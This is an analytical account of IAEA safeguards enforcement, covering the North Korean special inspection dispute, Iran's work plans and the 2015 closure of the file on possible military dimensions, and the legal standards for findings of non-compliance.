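Plutonium carries a clock. One of its isotopes, plutonium-241, decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14 years. Reprocessing removes the americium, which then starts to build up again. If t is the number of years since separation, then to a good approximation:

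americium-241 ÷ plutonium-241 = e^(0.0485 × t) − 1

The ratio is about 5% after one year, 10% after two and 16% after three. If North Korea had separated all its plutonium in 1990, all the samples should have had about the same ratio. Instead they pointed to at least three campaigns, in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

The second mismatch was in the plutonium's isotopes. Reprocessing leaves a little plutonium in the waste, which should have the same mixture of isotopes as the product from the same fuel. The plutonium in North Korea's waste did not match the plutonium it had shown to the inspectors, so there had to be more product that matched the waste, or more waste that matched the product, somewhere else.

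This was strong evidence that the declaration was incomplete, but it did not show the amount. The isotopes would have looked the same whether a campaign had produced a few grams or several kilograms. Hans Blix, the Director General, acknowledged that the IAEA could not tell which it was.

Analysing the missing waste might have answered the question, because its volume and composition depend on how much fuel a plant has processed. American satellite images showed two places near the plant that looked like waste stores. One was an older site that had been covered with earth and planted over. The other was a building whose lower floor was buried after workers had dug what looked like pipe trenches between it and the reprocessing plant. North Korea had declared neither and said that both were military sites unconnected to its nuclear programme.

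The IAEA gave North Korea several opportunities in the autumn of 1992 to explain the inconsistencies, as Heinonen recounts in his paper for UNIDIR, but the answers were not satisfactory. The case then moved quickly:

- On 9 February 1993 Blix formally requested a special inspection of the two sites. North Korea refused.
- On 22 February the Secretariat showed the satellite images to the Board in a closed meeting. North Korea objected that the IAEA was relying on intelligence from a hostile state.
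- On 25 February the Board decided that access was essential and urgent, and gave North Korea about a month.
- On 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT, which requires three months' notice.
- On 1 April the Board found North Korea in non-compliance and referred the case to the Security Council. The vote was 28 to 2, with China and Libya against and four members abstaining.

The Board made the referral because North Korea had broken its safeguards agreement and the IAEA could not verify that nobody had diverted nuclear material. Neither ground required the Board to decide how much plutonium was missing or whether the two sites contained waste. Once the Board had declared access essential and urgent, the refusal was itself a breach, regardless of any laboratory result.

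The finding did not get inspectors into the sites. In May the Security Council called on North Korea to comply but imposed no sanctions. After talks with the United States, North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the NPT one day before it would have taken effect. In the spring of 1994 it unloaded the reactor's fuel without the checks that could have revealed the core's history. That June the Board concluded that North Korea was widening its non-compliance.

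In October 1994 the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework. North Korea would freeze its plutonium programme under IAEA monitoring, and the United States would arrange for it to receive two power reactors. North Korea did not have to return to full compliance until a significant part of the reactor project was complete, and the project never got that far. The agreement collapsed in 2002, and North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Inspectors have not been in the country since April 2009, and they never examined the two sites.

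### Whether the power has lapsed

Some safeguards experts think the IAEA has let special inspections fall into disuse. Pierre Goldschmidt, who headed the Department of Safeguards from 1999 to 2005, was among those who urged it to demand one in Syria. Each time the Secretariat doesn't request one in an obvious case, the next request looks more extreme, and a government under suspicion can reasonably expect never to receive one. The Board acted on Syria's obstruction only after three years, whereas it found North Korea in non-compliance 51 days after Blix requested a special inspection there.

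The IAEA still has the legal power to demand special inspections. Defenders of this power argue that it helps even when unused, because a state that knows the IAEA could demand entry has a reason to offer it first. This is plausible, but there is little evidence to test it. Iran opened the Kalaye workshop in August 2003 without a formal demand, but it was also under heavy diplomatic pressure, a few months after the United States had invaded Iraq. Syria faced the same possibility and refused access.

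The North Korean case doesn't give much reason for confidence in the threat of a special inspection either. The demand led to a quick and clear finding but no access, and North Korea responded by announcing that it would leave the treaty. A Director General considering a special inspection today has to plan for the possibility that the state might respond the same way, particularly if it is close to having a weapon.

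The Board can also act on refused access without a special inspection. In February 2026 the IAEA saw regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored enriched uranium. The IAEA (2026) told the Board that it had asked to verify the design and inventory there, as it ordinarily can under Iran's safeguards agreement. Iran's failure to give access to nuclear sites led to its referral to the UN Security Council that September, according to Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

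The IAEA's ordinary access rights cover places and material that a state has declared. To enter a suspicious building that the state has not declared, the IAEA needs an Additional Protocol, an invitation or a special inspection. In mid-2025, 45 states had a comprehensive safeguards agreement in force but no Additional Protocol.

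## Iran's work plans and the file on possible military dimensions

The IAEA can also negotiate with a state over how and when the state will answer its questions. It did so three times in its first Iranian case, from 2002 to 2015, agreeing with Iran on a work plan in August 2007, a framework in November 2013 and a road map in July 2015. The hardest questions were about possible military dimensions (PMD), the IAEA's term for signs that Iran had done work relevant to a nuclear weapon.

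The agency had a practical reason to negotiate. Safeguards agreements cover nuclear material, but much weapons work, such as modelling a device on a computer, doesn't require any. In September 2005 ElBaradei reported that the IAEA had only limited legal authority to investigate such work.

### Breaches without a finding

In 2002 the public learned that Iran was building a large underground plant at Natanz and a plant at Arak to make heavy water, which some reactors use to slow neutrons. The IAEA raised its concerns with Iran that September. Heinonen notes in his paper for UNIDIR that the Secretariat's reports in the summer of 2003 referred to "failures to report" and avoided the word "non-compliance".

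On 12 September 2003 the Board used stronger language, deciding that it was "essential and urgent" for Iran to remedy all its failures by the end of October. It had used the same phrase ten years earlier to demand access in North Korea. The Board also called on Iran to stop enriching uranium, although the safeguards agreement did not forbid enrichment.

The foreign ministers of Britain, France and Germany then visited Tehran on 21 October, and Iran agreed to cooperate fully, sign an Additional Protocol and suspend enrichment. The ministers replied that, in their view, this should allow the Board to resolve the situation. Goldschmidt, then the head of safeguards, explains in *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* that people understood this as a promise not to seek a referral in November.

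On 10 November the Secretariat reported the undeclared enrichment and plutonium work. Iran confirmed its commitments under the bargain the same day. In its resolution of 26 November, the Board "strongly deplores" Iran's breaches but makes no finding of non-compliance. It also threatens to meet immediately to consider all its options if any further serious failures come to light. Nakamura and du Preez, in *Iran and the IAEA*, called this one last chance for Iran.

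The IAEA gained something from this restraint, because Iran acted as if its Additional Protocol were in force from December 2003 until February 2006, although it never ratified the protocol. During that time Iran declared a uranium mine at Gchine, in southern Iran, which later featured in two of the negotiated plans. But the Board had shown that a state could avoid a finding by making promises about the future, even when the Secretariat had documented its breaches.

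### The finding and the referral

The Board made its finding on 24 September 2005, by 22 votes to 1 with 12 abstentions. According to leaked accounts, Venezuela voted against it, and China and Russia abstained. In its resolution (IAEA, 2005), the Board based the finding on the breaches described in the November 2003 report, which was by then 22 months old. It also acknowledged that Iran had made good progress in correcting those breaches.

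In the meantime, Iran had ended part of its suspension of enrichment-related work. In August the Board asked it to restore the full suspension, including at the plant that made feed material for enrichment, and Iran did not. The suspension was voluntary under the terms of the resolution. The Board had sound legal grounds for its finding, but the timing depended on a dispute over a step that Iran's safeguards obligations did not require.

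In *Press Statement by Director General Mohamed ElBaradei on Iran*, ElBaradei told reporters that he had reported breaches and that it was the Board's job to judge whether they amounted to non-compliance. The legal test for that judgement has been disputed ever since. Iran later argued that its referral had no legal basis because the inspectors had never found it in non-compliance.

The Board put off the referral, and did so again in November. According to the U.S. government's *U.S. Statement to the IAEA Board of Governors on Iran Resolution* (2006), this was to give diplomacy another opportunity. China and Russia were also reluctant. On 31 January 2006 they met the United States and the three European countries in London and accepted a compromise, according to Security Council Report (2006), an organisation that follows the Council's work. The Board would report Iran to the Security Council,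 which would not act before receiving ElBaradei's next report in March.

The same day, Heinonen reported to the Board on the unanswered questions and on specific evidence that the programme might include weapons work. On 4 February the Board voted 27 to 3 for the referral, as RFE/RL's *IAEA Final Resolution* records. The agency then sent the Security Council all its reports and resolutions on the case.

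Iran responded to the referral by ending its voluntary application of the Additional Protocol, so inspectors lost much of their access. The Council ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear activities and imposed sanctions when Iran refused. By 2010 the Council had adopted six resolutions on Iran. The last required Iran to give the IAEA access without delay to all the sites, equipment, people and documents the IAEA requested.

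### The 2007 work plan

By the summer of 2007, Iran had still not provided the missing answers, despite the sanctions. Heinonen negotiated with an Iranian delegation in Vienna in July, and the IAEA's *Joint Press Briefing with Olli Heinonen* (2007) records his announcement of "fixed time schedules". On 21 August the two sides settled the text of what became known as the work plan, which the IAEA published as INFCIRC/711.

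The plan was a closed list, so the IAEA could not keep adding questions about the past. It covered seven issues:

- experiments with plutonium
- how Iran had acquired its centrifuge technology
- uranium particles at a technical university in Tehran
- a 15-page document from the black-market network, which described how to make uranium metal and shape it into parts
- experiments with polonium-210, a radioactive material with uses in both civilian industry and nuclear weapons
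- the Gchine mine
- the "alleged studies", a set of documents about suspected weapons work

Iran would address the issues one at a time. A table by the Carnegie Endowment (2008) gives the schedule for the later ones. Discussions on polonium were due two weeks after those on the particles and the metal document, and discussions on the mine were due two weeks after the IAEA had closed the polonium issue. The agency would have to wait for answers on the next issue if it refused to close the current one.

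The plan drew criticism as soon as it was public. Albright and Shire (2007), in *A Flawed IAEA-Iran Agreement on Resolving Outstanding Issues*, urged the Board to ask both Iran and the agency to clarify the plan's terms. A closed list of issues is poorly suited to an investigation, because a good answer often raises a new question. But without a closed list, Iran could reasonably have feared that each answer would only prolong the case.

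By 22 February 2008 the Secretariat regarded six of the seven issues as closed, completed or no longer outstanding. The Carnegie Endowment had estimated from the text of the plan that the Secretariat would finish with polonium in March and the mine in April, but it finished with both sooner. According to the IAEA, ElBaradei said the agency had been working on Iran for five years and had made "quite good progress" in the last four months.

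"No longer outstanding" was weaker than it sounds. It usually meant that Iran's explanation fitted the information the IAEA already had, as with the particles at the university. ElBaradei told the Board in March that the issues were not outstanding "at this stage" and that the agency was still looking for corroboration (*Introductory Statement by IAEA Director General Mohamed ElBaradei*).

The mine shows the limits of this test. A private company, Kimia Maadan, had helped set up the ore-processing plant there. Iran said its atomic energy organisation had hired the company and also used it to buy equipment, because sanctions made buying difficult. The documents Iran supplied were consistent with this, and the IAEA closed the issue. Several governments later told the agency that the company had also been a cover for work connected with a weapons project. Both accounts could be true, so checking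 Iran's explanation for consistency could not have revealed the second role.

The Secretariat also expanded the closed list. While settling the six issues, it found further matters that it wanted Iran to clarify, including how Iran had acquired the metal document, and added them to the one issue that remained open. The list also dealt only with the past. Between 2007 and 2010, according to the IAEA (2011), Iran failed to tell the agency in time about its decision to build an enrichment plant at Fordow, near Qom. It declared the plant only after the agency had learned of it from others.

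### Why the alleged studies stayed open

A member state had told the IAEA about the alleged studies documents in 2005. They ran to more than a thousand pages and included letters, reports, presentations, videos and engineering drawings. They described work on processing uranium, testing high explosives and fitting a new payload into a missile.

The work plan treated these documents differently from the other issues. Iran called the allegations baseless and politically motivated, and promised only to review what the IAEA gave it. In meetings in January and February 2008, its officials gave minimal responses. The agency then showed Iran more of the material, and in May Iran replied with a 117-page assessment. Iran confirmed some of the names, places and organisations in the documents, but concentrated on faults in their form and format and dismissed them as forgeries.

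The dispute could not end the way the others had. Iran had an innocent explanation for the mine and wanted the IAEA to accept it. It had no innocent explanation for at least some of the documents if they were genuine, and if they were forged, it could not easily prove that work described in them had never taken place. The IAEA depended on what the supplier of the documents would let it see and show. In May 2008 it could not yet demonstrate to Iran that the uranium work and the missile work were connected, and it saw documents linking them only later.

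Iran stopped discussing the matter substantively after August 2008. The IAEA wrote to Iran about new information in October 2010 but made no progress.

### The annex of November 2011

Amano, ElBaradei's successor, put the evidence before the Board in his report of November 2011. In a long annex, the Secretariat sorted the information into twelve areas. Amano summarised these as four kinds of activity: buying equipment through military bodies, developing undeclared sources of nuclear material, acquiring weapons information from the black-market network, and working on an Iranian weapon design, including tests of components.

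Some of this work also had civilian or conventional military uses, and some was specific to nuclear weapons. The information indicated that Iran had run a structured programme until senior officials halted it in late 2003, and that some activities might have continued afterwards.

The Secretariat explained why it found the information "overall, credible". Besides the alleged studies, it had received material from more than ten member states, including financial records and details of people's travel. It had itself gathered satellite images and published papers, and had interviewed people involved, including a leading member of the black-market network. It had also asked the state that supplied the alleged studies about that state's forensic tests on the documents. The sources agreed on technical content, the people and organisations involved, and dates.

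Agreement of this kind is good evidence only if the sources are independent. Governments share intelligence, so ten governments may be repeating what one informant told one of them. RUSI's *Iran's Nuclear Ambitions*, a commentary from a British defence institute, attributed the similarities between the annex and a 2007 US intelligence assessment to common sources. It asked why the IAEA had not published the material earlier if the agency and the main governments had had the underlying intelligence for years. It also noted that the tone was much more confident than in earlier reports.

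Heinonen, who had left the agency the year before, found the evidence detailed but said gaps remained. The Secretariat admitted that it understood the period after 2003 less well than the earlier period.

Later checks changed the Secretariat's assessment of some parts of the annex. It came to regard one indicator, concerning neutron sources, as weaker than it had thought. It also followed up a discrepancy from the main report. In August 2011 inspectors had measured uranium metal and process waste at the Jabr Ibn Hayan laboratory and found 19.8 kg less than the 270.7 kg Iran had declared, a shortfall of about 7%. In 2014 the IAEA concluded that measurement uncertainty could explain the shortfall, although uranium from the same laboratory came up again in Iran's second case.

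The Board responded to the report in November 2011 by calling on both sides to intensify their dialogue.

### Ten rounds of talks and a new framework

The dialogue began with an argument over procedure. Between January 2012 and May 2013, the IAEA and Iran held ten rounds of talks in Vienna and Tehran about a document setting out how they would resolve the issues. They never agreed on it and abandoned the attempt in October 2013.

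Iran was by then negotiating with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States over its nuclear programme. On 11 November 2013 the IAEA and Iran signed the Framework for Cooperation, and thirteen days later Iran and the six powers reached an interim deal.

Under the framework, Iran would take practical measures in small steps, and it eventually agreed on eighteen with the IAEA. Fifteen of them, such as giving access to the Gchine mine, concerned the declared programme, and Iran carried out all fifteen before the end of 2014. The other three concerned possible military dimensions. By July 2015 Iran had completed only one of these, on detonators, and had held technical discussions on the other two.

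### The road map and its deadlines

On 14 July 2015 Iran and the six powers concluded the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), usually called the Iran nuclear deal. It would limit Iran's nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The same day, Amano and the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation signed a road map for finishing the investigation by the end of the year. The IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran’s Nuclear Programme* (2015) reproduces its text and records what each side did:

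| Step | Deadline in 2015 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Iran explains the issues in writing and supplies documents | 15 August | Iran did so on 15 August |
| The IAEA reviews the answers and sends further questions | 15 September | The IAEA sent them on 8 September |
| Meetings, visits and other technical work end | 15 October | The last visit was on 15 October |
| The Director General gives the Board a final assessment | 15 December | Amano issued it on 2 December |

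The work covered all twelve areas of the 2011 annex. For each area, the Secretariat listed its indicators, any information it had obtained since then, and its questions to Iran. The road map left the technical details to two separate arrangements, one of them for Parchin, and did not include the text of either.

The assessment was due by the last deadline, whatever the quality of Iran's answers. Iran could no longer postpone a verdict by withholding answers, because Amano could not keep the file open to wait for better ones.

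In 2014, Iran gave the IAEA a list of five accidents to support its claim that it had developed detonators for safety reasons. The agency found that these accidents did not fit the dates and had nothing to do with the detonator programme. On 15 October 2015, the final day for technical work, Iran listed six more accidents, at least one of which did not appear to involve a detonator. It also let inspectors into two workshops that day that featured in the alleged studies.

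### The building at Parchin

Member states had given the IAEA information, including satellite images, indicating that Iran had installed a large cylinder at the Parchin military complex in 2000 and put up a building around it. The cylinder appeared to be a chamber for explosives experiments. The IAEA asked for access to the building in February 2012.

Over the next three years, satellite images showed workers covering the building, altering its walls and replacing part of its roof. Large amounts of liquid ran out of the building. Five other structures at the location disappeared, and a wide area of ground was scraped and landscaped.

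Iranian staff took the disputed swipe samples in September 2015. The agency told its critics that it had made sure the samples came from the right place and had kept them under an unbroken chain of custody. That addresses the fear of swapped samples well, but it addresses technique less fully, because a person who wipes lightly or misses a dusty corner collects less material, and an inspector who takes the samples can change the plan on the spot.

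On 20 September Amano and the head of the Department of Safeguards entered the building. They saw no cylinder, but they saw signs of recent refurbishment and an incomplete ventilation system. Iran said the building had always been a store for chemicals used in making explosives. The samples contained no explosive compounds or ingredients to support this. They contained two particles that appeared to be processed natural uranium, which the IAEA considered too few to indicate any work with nuclear material.

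On 14 October Iran disputed the satellite evidence with an aerial photograph of its own. The Secretariat obtained more images from other sources, and these again suggested that a large cylinder had been at the location in the summer of 2000.

The IAEA concluded that the evidence did not support Iran's account of the building. It could not establish what had happened inside, and it said Iran's alterations since 2012 had "seriously undermined" effective verification. More than three and a half years had passed since the IAEA first requested access, and for most of that time the Security Council's demand for access without delay had been legally binding.

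### What the final assessment found

Iran's answers and the IAEA's conclusions often disagreed:

| Area | What Iran said or did | What the IAEA concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | Confirmed much of the information about the bodies involved, but denied a coordinated weapons programme | Before the end of 2003 Iran had a structure suitable for coordinating weapons-relevant work |
| Nuclear material | Gave access to the Gchine mine | No sign of undeclared production beyond what Iran had declared after the fact |
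| Detonators | Attributed them to safety and the oil industry | Relevant to a nuclear weapon, but with growing civilian and conventional military uses |
| Computer modelling | Denied that anybody had modelled a nuclear weapon | Iran had done so before 2004 and between 2005 and 2009, in an incomplete and fragmented way |
| Fitting a payload to a missile | Showed inspectors two workshops | The workshops matched the documents, but the IAEA had no other new information |

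The IAEA had received no new information since 2011 on purchasing, preparations for a test, or the system for arming and firing a warhead. Iranian officials also refused to discuss some of their explosives modelling because it had conventional military uses.

Overall, the IAEA assessed that Iran had carried out a range of activities relevant to a nuclear weapon as a coordinated effort before the end of 2003, and some activities afterwards. It also assessed that these activities had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies and the acquisition of certain skills and capabilities. The IAEA had no credible indications of such activities after 2009, or that Iran had diverted nuclear material in connection with any of this work.

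The agency made this judgement on the balance of evidence. Amano told the Board that the agency could not "reconstruct all the details" of what Iran had done, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear agency formally ends probe of Iran* (2015). The finding of no credible indications after 2009 carries less weight than the positive finding about the years before 2004, because the agency always had less information about the later period. Iran's chief delegate, Reza Najafi, continued to deny any weapons work.

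### How the Board closed the item

Press TV (2015), an Iranian state broadcaster, reported that the six powers submitted a draft resolution on 7 December, five days after the assessment came out. The Board adopted it on 15 December without opposition.

In the IAEA's *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action implementation and verification and monitoring* (2015), the Board "notes" the final assessment. It then notes that both sides had carried out all the activities in the road map on schedule, and "that this closes the Board's consideration of this item". The Board's stated ground for closing the file was therefore that the procedure was complete. It did not endorse the assessment or decide whether any of the weapons-related work had breached Iran's safeguards agreement.

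The Board also agreed to cancel its twelve earlier resolutions on Iran, including the 2005 non-compliance finding and the 2006 referral. The cancellation would take effect once the IAEA had verified that Iran had taken the first steps under the nuclear deal. A new agenda item on monitoring the deal would replace the old one. The Director General could still report any new concern to the Board and the Security Council at any time.

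Governments were open about the connection with the deal. In *Adoption of the IAEA Board of Governors Resolution on Iran's Nuclear Program*, Kerry (2015), then US Secretary of State, welcomed the vote because it let the Board turn to carrying out the agreement. Norman (2015) reported in *IAEA Board Agrees to Close File on Iran’s Past Nuclear Activities* that the vote kept Iran on course for large-scale sanctions relief. Iran sent the IAEA its own written response to the assessment on 7 January 2016, three weeks after the Board closed the item.

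### Did the plans help or hinder?

Supporters of negotiated plans can argue that states cooperated less without them. Iran gave the IAEA almost nothing on possible military dimensions between August 2008 and November 2013, even though the Security Council had ordered it to cooperate and had imposed sanctions. North Korea answered a demand for a special inspection by announcing that it would leave the NPT, and Syria stopped responding. Under its three plans, Iran handed over documents, opened the Gchine mine and two workshops, confirmed much of what the IAEA had heard about its organisations and let the Director General into Parchin.

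The plans were not the only reason Iran cooperated. It cooperated most in 2015, when it stood to gain relief from sanctions, and the ten rounds of talks in 2012 and 2013 show that willingness to negotiate a plan was not enough. But sanctions were also in force during those talks. The most likely explanation is that Iran needed both an incentive and a procedure that limited what the IAEA could ask.

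The complaint that Iran rationed its answers is well founded. In 2007 it settled the issues for which it had a usable explanation and left the weapons documents until last. Under the framework it completed every measure on its declared programme but only one of the three on military dimensions. It also submitted some evidence on the last permitted day, too late for another round of questions.

Rationing had a limited effect on the final assessment. The IAEA did not count Iran's silence in Iran's favour, and it contradicted Iran on three of the most important points: the coordinated effort, the computer modelling and the building at Parchin. Amano called the assessment "factual, technically sound and balanced", according to the IAEA. There is no obvious sign that the politics of the deal softened it, although it would have been more convenient for the six powers if the agency had found nothing.

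The Board did respond to the assessment on political grounds. It closed the file because Iran had completed the procedure agreed in the road map, even though the Secretariat had just reported that Iran had obstructed verification at Parchin. Under the deal, Iran agreed to apply the Additional Protocol again, and the Board's defenders could argue that wider inspections in future were worth more than an admission about work that had mostly ended twelve years earlier. That was a reasonable bargain, but the Board could have let the deal go ahead and kept the unanswered questions on its agenda.

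The Board also gave up its earlier finding. When uranium particles at undeclared locations raised new questions about the same period, the Secretariat tried two more negotiated plans, the joint statements of 2022 and 2023. The Board then had to make a new finding of non-compliance, in June 2025, before it could refer Iran again.

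## When a breach counts as non-compliance

The texts that govern a finding are short, differ on whether the Board must report a breach, and do not define non-compliance. This leaves room for disputes such as Iran's objection that the inspectors had never found it in non-compliance.

### The legal texts

Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute makes inspectors responsible for determining whether a state is complying with its agreement. They "shall report any non-compliance to the Director General", who passes the report to the Board. If the Board finds non-compliance, it must tell the state to remedy it "forthwith" and report it to all IAEA members, the Security Council and the General Assembly.

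The article calls the accused state the "recipient State" because it was originally written for the agency's aid projects. Findlay (2015) points out in *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting* that the IAEA now applies the article to all safeguards agreements.

INFCIRC/153 addresses this in two paragraphs, neither of which uses the word "non-compliance". Paragraph 18 lets the Board demand "essential and urgent" action, as it did with North Korea in 1993. Under paragraph 19, if the Board finds that the IAEA "is not able to verify that there has been no diversion", the Board "may make the reports provided for" in Article XII.C. It must first consider how much assurance the inspections have provided and give the state "every reasonable opportunity" to reassure the Board.

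Under Article XII.C of the Statute, the Board "shall" report a breach that has occurred, whereas under paragraph 19 it "may" report when the IAEA cannot rule one out.

The Board has another route to the Security Council under Article III.B.4 of the Statute, which requires the agency to notify the Council of questions within the Council's competence. Findlay suggests this could suit a case with strong suspicions but no conclusive evidence. The Board cited both this article and Article XII.C in its 2005 resolution on Iran.

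### A word without a definition

The IAEA's 2022 glossary defines non-compliance as a state's violation of its obligations under its safeguards agreement. Taken literally, this wording covers both a secret enrichment plant and an accounting report that arrives a week late. Heinonen's paper for UNIDIR lists "violating the agreed recording and reporting system" among the examples from the glossary's previous edition. Alvira (2026), in *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA*, notes that neither the Board nor the General Conference has tried to agree on a definition.

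Governments have reasons to leave it vague when a breach counts as non-compliance. According to Findlay, they worry about frivolous or malicious accusations and know that any rule they write for others could also apply to them.

### What the IAEA has to show

Former officials and other specialists argue for three grounds: diversion, failure to declare, and refusal to cooperate.

Diversion is the most obvious ground for a non-compliance finding and the hardest to establish. Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, applies the balance of probabilities, the usual standard in international fact-finding, so the Board needs enough evidence to conclude that diversion is more likely than not. It doesn't have to find a weapon, because diversion includes use for purposes unknown. But the Board cannot treat the fact that it doesn't know the purpose as proof of diversion, and the agency must seriously investigate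 any reasonable explanation from the state.

Carlson also rejects a narrower description in the IAEA's 2001 glossary, which mentioned only the removal of declared material from a safeguarded plant. If that were the whole meaning, a state could escape the charge by never declaring the material.

To establish a failure to declare, the IAEA has to show that the material, plant or activity existed and that the agreement required the state to declare it. A laboratory result or the state's admission may be enough. It is harder to decide which failures are serious enough to count as non-compliance. Carlson presumes that any undeclared item may be part of a plan to divert material, so the state has to satisfy the IAEA that it is not. The Board then has to consider the type and amount of material, how it might help that particular state obtain a weapon, and any sign of weapons research. A misunderstanding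 of the rules might explain a few grams of uranium in a university laboratory, but if the state had an undeclared enrichment plant, Carlson thinks the Board would conclude that diversion was the most likely explanation.

To find a state non-compliant for refusing to cooperate, the IAEA has to show that it was entitled to what it requested and that the state made no good-faith effort to satisfy the request, even by other means. It does not have to reach any view on diversion. Bytchkov and Carlson, in *Conceptualisation in the IAEA safeguards system and the formation of safeguards culture*, describe the assumption underlying safeguards that non-compliance produces anomalies inspectors should be able to detect, so if they detect none, the IAEA may conclude that the state is complying. That inference fails if the state keeps the inspectors out. The IAEA therefore needs a separate ground for obstruction,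 because otherwise a state could make a non-compliance finding harder to reach by obstructing inspectors more.

If a state has good reason to keep inspectors away for a limited time, such as a major safety problem, paragraph 76(d) of INFCIRC/153 requires the state and the IAEA to agree promptly on arrangements that let the agency do its work. Nobody had invoked it by 2022. In September 2026 Iran defended its denial of access by citing the Israeli and US attacks on its plants, as reported in Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). On Carlson's reading of the provision, bomb damage could justify a delay or a different method of checking, but not an open-ended refusal.

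### Whether the Board must report

Carlson defines non-compliance as a material breach, which in treaty law means the violation of a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose. He infers this from Article XII.C, which requires the Board to report any non-compliance it finds to the Security Council. He reasons that a breach reported there must be serious enough to affect international peace and security.

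In his view, the word "may" in paragraph 19 gives the Board a power and does not excuse it from a duty. The negotiators of INFCIRC/153 doubted that the IAEA could ever prove diversion, so they wanted the Board to be able to act if suspicion remained after the agency had done what it could.

Carlson relies on a history of the negotiations that American participants compiled in 1984 and participants from other countries reviewed. The official records are not available, so this is probably the best evidence there is, though it comes mainly from one delegation. It does not fully support his reading. According to the history, paragraph 19 lets the Board act even when it "cannot reach a definitive finding of non-compliance". That suggests that an inability to verify is a separate reason for reporting a state, whereas Carlson treats it as a basis for finding non-compliance. The Board gave both reasons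 when it reported North Korea in 1993.

In his UNIDIR paper, Heinonen reads "may" differently and concludes that the Board can choose whether to report. This disagreement matters less in practice. Even if Carlson is right, the Board decides whether a breach is material, so members who don't want to refer a state can decline to make that finding, as the Board did with South Korea and Egypt.

### Consistent naming or discretion

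Goldschmidt argues in *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* that failing to declare nuclear material or activities is never a small technical mistake, and that the IAEA must call it non-compliance if it went on for a long time or the state concealed it deliberately. His other clear cases of non-compliance include producing nuclear material without declaring it, obstructing inspectors and building a plant without informing the agency.

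Goldschmidt supports his case with the wording of Director General ElBaradei's reports from 2003 to 2005. ElBaradei wrote that Iran and Libya were in breach of their "obligation to comply" with their agreements. He wrote only that South Korea and Egypt had failed to report material and activities in accordance with their obligations. Goldschmidt considers all four cases non-compliance and says Iran has tried to exploit the inconsistency.

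Goldschmidt therefore proposed that any special report on a state count as a report of non-compliance unless the Director General said otherwise. The Board could still adjust the consequences to the seriousness of the case. Critics might reply that the Secretariat would then avoid special reports and mention breaches only in its yearly report, in less detail. Goldschmidt answers that officials would not risk covering up something that later proved to be a sign of secret nuclear work. His answer is persuasive for a suspected enrichment plant, but less so for old laboratory experiments, where officials would risk little by keeping quiet.

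Findlay argues for discretion. None of the cases up to 2015 followed the simple path in the Statute, and he expects any definition of non-compliance to be hard to apply when the evidence is "suspicious but not damning". The Board may want to give a state time to explain itself or return to compliance. It may also prefer to keep control of a case rather than refer it to the Security Council.

A finding can also have effects that the Board does not control. Israel attacked Iran one day after the June 2025 finding, and Alvira warns that people can mistake a finding for proof of a secret weapons programme. This risk is the best reason for caution about Goldschmidt's proposal, which assumes that governments will treat a mild finding as mild. But if the Board uses its discretion to give similar breaches different names, an accused state can plausibly say that it is being punished for its politics.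 The Board could reduce both problems by naming breaches consistently and stating in each resolution what it has not established.

### Who makes the finding, and when

The Statute gives inspectors the task of "determining whether there is compliance", but it also refers to non-compliance that the Board "finds to have occurred". In 1991 the Secretariat itself used the term when Blix told the Board that Iraq "has not been in compliance". According to Findlay, since 2003 the Secretariat has no longer considered itself bound to use the term and has left the formal judgement to the Board.

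This practice undermines Iran's argument about its referral. ElBaradei did not use the word "non-compliance" in his report on Libya either, and the Board still made a finding. The Board needs the Secretariat to describe the breaches.

Governments have been inconsistent about who should judge compliance. In 1997 the United States and Britain feared that Blix would be too favourable to Iraq, and urged him to "stick to the facts" and leave judgements on compliance to the Security Council. A few years later the United States pressed the Secretariat to call Iran's conduct non-compliance.

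The Director General retains considerable influence because he decides whether to settle a matter with the state or take it to the Board. Findlay notes that he can also use informal briefings to test how members would receive a firmer conclusion. Political judgement can therefore affect a case well before any vote.

Neither the Statute nor any other text sets a deadline for the Board's report to the Security Council. Goldschmidt concludes that the Board can make a finding and report it later, although it has to report it eventually. The Board has done this twice with Iran. It waited just over four months in 2005 and 2006. After its finding of 12 June 2025 (The Jerusalem Post, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*), it waited almost fifteen months. A delay gives the state a reason to cooperate, but if the Board could wait indefinitely, the requirement that it "shall report"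 would mean very little.

### The findings so far

The Board has made seven main findings about six states:

| State and date of finding | Ground | Vote | Report to the Security Council and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, July 1991 | Undeclared nuclear material | 31 to 1, 3 abstentions | Reported at once; the Council had already ordered Iraq to disarm |
| Romania, June 1992 | Undeclared plutonium separation | No vote; statement by the chair | Reported for information |
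| North Korea, April 1993 | Breach of its agreement, including refusal of a special inspection; IAEA unable to rule out diversion | 28 to 2, 4 abstentions | Reported at once; the Council called for compliance, but imposed sanctions only after the 2006 nuclear test |
| Libya, March 2004 | Undeclared material and enrichment work | No vote | Reported for information; the Council welcomed Libya's cooperation |
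| Iran, September 2005 | Undeclared material and activities, including enrichment | 22 to 1, 12 abstentions | Reported in February 2006; sanctions from December 2006 |
| Syria, June 2011 | Undeclared reactor | 17 to 6, 11 abstentions | Reported at once; no action |
| Iran, June 2025 | Failure to cooperate over undeclared material and activities | 19 to 3, 11 abstentions | Reported in September 2026; action unlikely |

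The Board found further non-compliance by Iraq in September 1991 and by North Korea in February 2003, after North Korea expelled the inspectors.

The Board did not have to show in any of these cases that nuclear material had gone into a weapon. Most of the findings concerned a failure to declare. Obstruction was central to the North Korean case and the second Iranian one. According to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026), the latest referral was for Iran's failure to cooperate in an investigation of uranium traces. The Arms Control Association expects no action from the Security Council because China and Russia opposed the referral.

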